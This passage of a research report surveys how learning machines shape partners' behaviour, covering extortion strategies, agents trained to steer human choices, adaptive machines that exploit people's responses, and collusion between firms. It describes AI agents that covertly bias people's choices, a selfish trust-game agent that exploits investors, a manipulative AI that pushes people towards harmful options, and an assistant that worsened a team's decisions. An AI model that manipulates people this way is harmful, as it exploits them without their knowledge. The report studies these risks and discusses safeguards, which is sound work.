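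DUOS would have earned more if it had yielded. In the field without SHAPER, a version that Lee and colleagues trained on chicken itself yielded to M-FOS and earned 0.98 against it instead of 0.11. DUOS's average rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but M-FOS's rose more, from 1.60 to 2.31, and DUOS fell from first place to third. A designer would therefore prefer the version that yields to maximize payoff, but the version that crashes to beat rivals. The version that yields was also far easier for an opponent trained against it to exploit.

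### Partners that make leading unprofitable

A partner can also resist without wanting to lead. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for strategies in the prisoner's dilemma against which an extortioner earns the most by offering a fair split. These strategies, which they call unbending, include the generous strategies from the section on extortion.

If the leader uses extortion and the partner uses a generous strategy with a factor of 3, each enforces a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. The outcome is the point where the two lines cross.

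| Leader's extortion factor | Leader | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

Here, a leader with a higher extortion factor earns less, though it would earn more against a partner who always cooperates. The best factor here is 1, which is tit-for-tat. Pavlov, another of Chen and Fu's examples, has a similar effect. It limits an extortioner with a factor of 3 to 2.36 a round and earns 1.45 itself.

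Against a factor of 3, the partner could earn 1.91 a round by always cooperating. If it holds out with the generous strategy, it earns 0.41 a round less until the leader changes its terms. Once the leader lowers its factor to 1, the partner earns 1.09 a round more than it would have by always cooperating, so about three rounds at the new factor make up for eight rounds of holding out. If the leader is a program that never changes, the partner loses 0.41 a round for as long as the game lasts.

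Unbending strategies are fixed, but a learner can also resist extortion. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied learners that judge a change of strategy by its effect on the two players' total payoff and on the gap between them. These two goals conflict against an extortioner. Full cooperation against an extortion factor of 3 gives the highest total, 5.64, but also a gap of 1.82. The players earn the same only if both defect. A learner that puts enough weight on equality will therefore defect, and both players will earn 1, whereas the extortioner would have earned 3.73 if the learner had cooperated. A leader that is also learning then has a strong reason to offer equal terms.

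McAvoy and colleagues also let learning rules compete in a population, where rules with higher long-run payoffs spread. Purely selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games they examined, and selection favoured rules that give some weight to the partner's payoff. So a learner that resists unequal outcomes can do better over time than one that always plays its best response, even though it loses payoff in some pairings.

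McAvoy and colleagues then went back to the data from the 2014 experiment, in which students played extortionate and generous programs. Against a generous program, a student who wants the highest payoff and a student who wants equality should both move towards full cooperation, where each player earns 3. The two aims conflict only against extortionate programs. In those games, the team found that selfish learning couldn't explain what the students did. A concern for fairness could explain it, but so could the students' habit of replying in kind.

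## Risks when machines shape human behaviour

The students who withheld cooperation from extortionate programs could work out from the payoff table that the program earned more than they did. People can resist a leader this way only if they notice it is taking advantage of them, and a machine that has learned how people learn can make this hard to notice.

### Steering people who don't know it

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer human choices. In their simplest task, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares, and some choices earn a cent. Before each choice, the program sets which squares will pay. It is trained to make the person prefer one square, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each.

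The method has three steps:

1. Train a model of human learning. Using records of 484 people who had done the task without a steering agent, the researchers trained a small neural network with a memory to predict each person's next choice.
2. Train the steering agent against this model by trial and error, giving it a point whenever the simulated person picks the target.
3. Let the agent play real people. The model tracks each person's choices and tells the agent what the person is likely to do next.

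The 157 people who met the trained agent picked the target square 70% of the time. The agent typically rewards the target several times in a row at the start and then only occasionally. It places the other square's rewards in rounds when the person is unlikely to choose that square, so the person finds few of them and has reason to think the square is worse. *Attractor Inversion* fitted small networks to people's choices in a task of this kind and found that steering agents significantly changed only how people respond when a choice goes unrewarded.

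*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an algorithm that got nearly the same result without a trained model. It rewards the target option in a regular pattern with slowly lengthening gaps, and stops the pattern if the person tries the other option. The algorithm won an international competition to bias people's choices under the same limit of 25 rewards per option. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, while the rest earned 24.6.

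The trust game is closer to the games in earlier sections. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and invests some of them with the machine. The investment triples, and the machine returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues recorded 232 people playing a machine that chose its repayments at random. These people usually invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers trained a model on these choices and used it to train two agents, one to maximise its own total and the other to make the two players' totals as equal as possible.

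The selfish agent, which played 209 people, repays generously at first, then cuts its repayments sharply and returns nothing in the last round. If someone invests only 4 units early on, it may return 75% of the tripled amount, so the person ends the round with 25 units and the agent with 3. This is an example of strategic teaching. The selfish agent earned significantly more than the random machine or the agent trained for equal totals.

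The agent trained for equal totals played 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players than the other two machines did. It also has to teach people to invest more, because it can't equalise a round when they invest less than 5 units. If someone invests 4, they keep 16, and the agent has only 12 even if it returns nothing. The agent repays generously in early rounds to encourage larger investments, which it can divide more evenly. When someone invests 10 units, it returns around 30%, which leaves each player with about 20. People invested more with this agent as the game went on.

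The best reason not to read too much into these experiments is that they used brief, artificial tasks with only a few cents at stake. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges was negligible after correcting for publication bias. Steering agents are also specialised for the kind of learner they were trained on. The agent that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on human data steered a Q-learner to the target option in only 55% of its choices, and the one trained on Q-learners managed only 58% with simulated people. But data from ordinary play were enough to train an agent to steer people, and a company may already have such data about its users.

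Machines that talk have more ways to influence people. In the emotional scenarios of *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people shifted towards harmful options in 42% of cases after interacting with a manipulative AI agent, compared with 13% after interacting with a neutral one. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant learned how a human team's trust changed over time and used this to worsen the team's decisions.

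### Steering through speed and commitment

A machine can also influence people without a model of how they learn. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people move a cursor to choose a number *h* between −1 and 1. Their task was to keep a bar showing their current cost as short as possible. The machine chose a number *m*, which the person couldn't see. Each player's cost depended on both numbers, and the two costs were lowest at different pairs of numbers.

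Three groups of 20 people played against machines that had the same costs but adapted in different ways. The table shows the outcomes game theory predicts, with costs calculated from the paper's formulas.

| How the machine adapts | *h*, *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its number fixed at the Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Best-responds almost instantly | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
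| Estimates how the person responds to it and optimises against that estimate | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its response rule to lower its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first group faced machines that adapted at seven different speeds. People ended up close to the first row with the slowest machine and close to the second with the fastest. A machine that responds instantly makes the person the leader, because the bar shows the person's cost at each position after the machine has responded. The machine's own cost is the same in both rows, so here slow adaptation leaves the person worse off without lowering the machine's cost.

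In the second group, play shifted towards the third row, which favours the person. A more sophisticated machine therefore doesn't always get a higher payoff.

In the third group, the machine responded to *h* with *L* × *h*. If *L* is 1, the machine copies the person, whose best position is then 0.2. If *L* is 5/11, the person's best position is 0, so *m* is also 0, which is the best outcome for the machine. To reach this outcome without the person's cost formula, the machine tried two nearby values of *L* in successive 20-second trials, compared its own costs, and moved *L* in the direction that lowered them. After ten comparisons, its costs were not significantly different from zero.

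The people in the third group responded sensibly to the bar throughout. Like Godfather, the machine controlled the outcome by committing to a response, and each person's best choice given that response was the one that served the machine's goal.

Whether these people were harmed depends on what their outcome is compared with. Their predicted cost is a fifth higher than with a machine that follows instantly, but a third lower than with one that never adapts. The steering left both players better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

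*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, gave the players two-dimensional choices. As the machine adapted faster, play again moved from the Nash equilibrium to the outcome where the person leads. The machine's cost was lowest at a middle speed, where it was close to the minimum possible. A machine tuned to minimise its own cost would therefore adapt more slowly than the person would like, even with the same goal and learning rule.

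Isa and colleagues then showed 30 new people a grid of shaded dots giving the costs of nearby positions, instead of a single reading of their current cost. The grid moved their choices towards the Nash equilibrium, the worse outcome for them. The dots show what each position would cost if the machine stayed where it was, so a person who relies on them treats the machine as fixed and gives up the advantage of leading.

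The same technique can also serve the person. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum in a Repeated Human-Machine Interaction Game* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a machine that tries to minimise a person's cost function without being given it. The machine varies its response rule, measures how the person reacts, and updates its estimate of the person's best outcome. In the simplest version, if the person always best-responds, the remaining error halves with each update after the first. In tests with 140 people, the estimates consistently converged on the right answer. However, the experimenters chose people's cost functions, and the machine had no competing goal.

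### Goodwill towards a leader

People who come to dislike a leader may stop dealing with it, so a leader could lose more in future business than it gains in the game. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) measured both sides of this trade-off in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*. They had 96 people play four games of 50 rounds each, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a program.

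Half of the people played S#, the program from the block game with the robot arm, and the other half played a more lenient program, EEE#. After being exploited, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time and EEE# 27%. Each program used four styles of communication, one per game: friendly (following the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*), factual, rude and silent.

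Influence was measured by the program's payoff and how often the person cooperated. Goodwill was measured by asking people whether they would play the same partner again, which partner was their favourite, and how they rated each one on eight traits, including "likable", "selfish" and "tendency to bully".

Among the versions that talked, S# earned more than EEE#, and people earned less with S# than with EEE#. When S# was friendly or factual, people rated it as highly as EEE# and were just as keen to play it again. When it was rude or silent, it did poorly on both measures. Both programs had less influence when they were silent than when they talked, even rudely.

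In a second study with 48 people, the researchers removed S#'s ability to announce plans and understand proposals. Friendly talk without that ability did no better than silence on any of the four measures. The full version did best on all four, and people also said they understood its intentions best.

A firm leader can therefore keep people's goodwill if it explains itself politely. This helps designers, but it makes satisfaction ratings a poor check on how a machine treats people, since these people were as happy with a partner that left them with less money. The main results also combine the bullying rating with the other seven, so they don't show whether people felt bullied.

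### Harm to outsiders

Most researchers in this field count mutual cooperation as a success, but between competitors it can mean collusion against their customers. Littman and Stone took their idea of a leader from bidders who use threats to divide up radio licences at the seller's expense. One such auction brought in over $16 billion in 2001.

In Littman and Stone's daily auction, the two bidders together make $2 a day if they compete and $6 if one uses the Godfather strategy to teach the other to hold back. The bidders' extra $4 comes from the seller, whose income falls from $6 to $2.

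Holding firm may affect outsiders differently. Suppose the firms in Dürsch and colleagues' duopoly sell to buyers, whose gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. These figures follow from the price formula:

| | Price | Firms' combined profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 37 | 2,592 | 2,592 |
| Both firms hold back | 55 | 2,916 | 1,458 |
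| One firm leads, the other gives way | 28 | 2,187 | 3,281 |

In this market, teaching a rival to limit output raises the two firms' combined profit by 324 but leaves buyers 1,134 worse off. A firm that instead leads by flooding the market hurts its rival but benefits buyers.

Learning programs sometimes come to cooperate without a leader, but a leader strategy such as Godfather can make cooperation much more reliable. A firm could try this on a rival that sets prices using a Q-learner with memory, with its own prices as both offer and threat.

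Real markets are harder to lead, because they have many possible prices, changing demand and often more than two sellers. Even so, a ban on discussing prices doesn't stop firms from making threats through the prices themselves. Sellers of licences have a more direct defence, because hiding which bidder made which bid in an auction would make threats much harder to convey.

### The case for shaping

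A machine that never tries to influence people isn't necessarily safer. People exploited the self-driving car that always gave way, and they often got away with exploiting EEE#, which earned less for its owner than S# did. Chasnov and colleagues' first experiment also suggests that a designer can't avoid influencing people. People reached different outcomes depending on whether the machine kept its number fixed, adapted slowly or adapted quickly, so whichever design the designer chose affected the outcome.

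Teaching can also help both players, as it did when Godfather played the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the agent trained to equalize the players' totals used repayments to encourage larger investments, which add two units to the combined total for each unit invested.

Even restricting people's choices can improve their results. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. Those whose options an AI had narrowed did about 30% better than those who played alone, and slightly better than the AI itself. But this was a one-player task in which the person and the AI had the same goal, so it is weaker evidence than the other examples for shaping behaviour when goals conflict.

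### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to tell people they are dealing with a machine, but the evidence on this is mixed. Wang and colleagues' extortionate program did best against students who knew it was a program. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study from the same year in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was making a partner's decisions, and everyone ended up worse off. People who weren't sure whether an AI was involved behaved normally.

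Disclosing the machine's strategy may help more. In Whiting and colleagues' study, the robot and its human partners both earned more when the robot announced its strategy, and S# did better on every measure when it could explain its plans. However, announcing a strategy also makes a commitment more credible. The greediest leader in this report's examples, a program that defects for the first 67 of 100 rounds, works only on a partner who can inspect it beforehand, so full disclosure would help it.

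Limiting the outcomes a machine may aim for addresses this problem directly. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two agents by the same method and changed only the goal, so an operator could allow one and forbid the other. Chasnov and colleagues argue that limits on algorithms may be necessary when a machine's goals conflict with people's. The European Union's AI Act sets a limit of this kind. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which would not include the loss of a few cents in a trust game.

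CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, pointed to the national AI Ethics Framework, which it had helped the government produce, and said that organisations should learn what such technologies can and can't do. This advice leaves each organisation to decide which goals are acceptable.

Any limit needs a benchmark for harm. One option is to require that people do at least as well as they would with a machine that follows them. Bully fails this test in chicken, because a person who swerves every time earns 1.5, less than the 2.5 that two followers average. Chasnov and colleagues' steering machine also fails if the comparison is with a machine that follows instantly, but it passes if the comparison is with one that never adapts. Neither version protects outsiders, because two bidders who split the gains from a rigged auction equally would satisfy any rule about how they treat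 each other.

A right to leave limits how much a leader can take if people have a better alternative. Suppose a person in the prisoner's dilemma can leave for an alternative worth 2 points a round. An extortioner must then offer at least 2 points a round for full cooperation, which limits its extortion factor to about 2.7 and its own average to 3.67. If the alternative is worth 2.5, the limits fall to about 1.6 and 3.33. Without an alternative, the leader's average could approach 4.33.

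The right to leave is less useful to people who can't tell that they are losing. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' players could switch to the other option at any time, but what they had seen of it suggested that it paid less. The investors in the trust game could keep all 20 units in any round, but the selfish agent's early repayments gave them a reason to invest. An operator or regulator who can compare many people's results with and without the machine's steering can detect the loss more easily than any one of those people.
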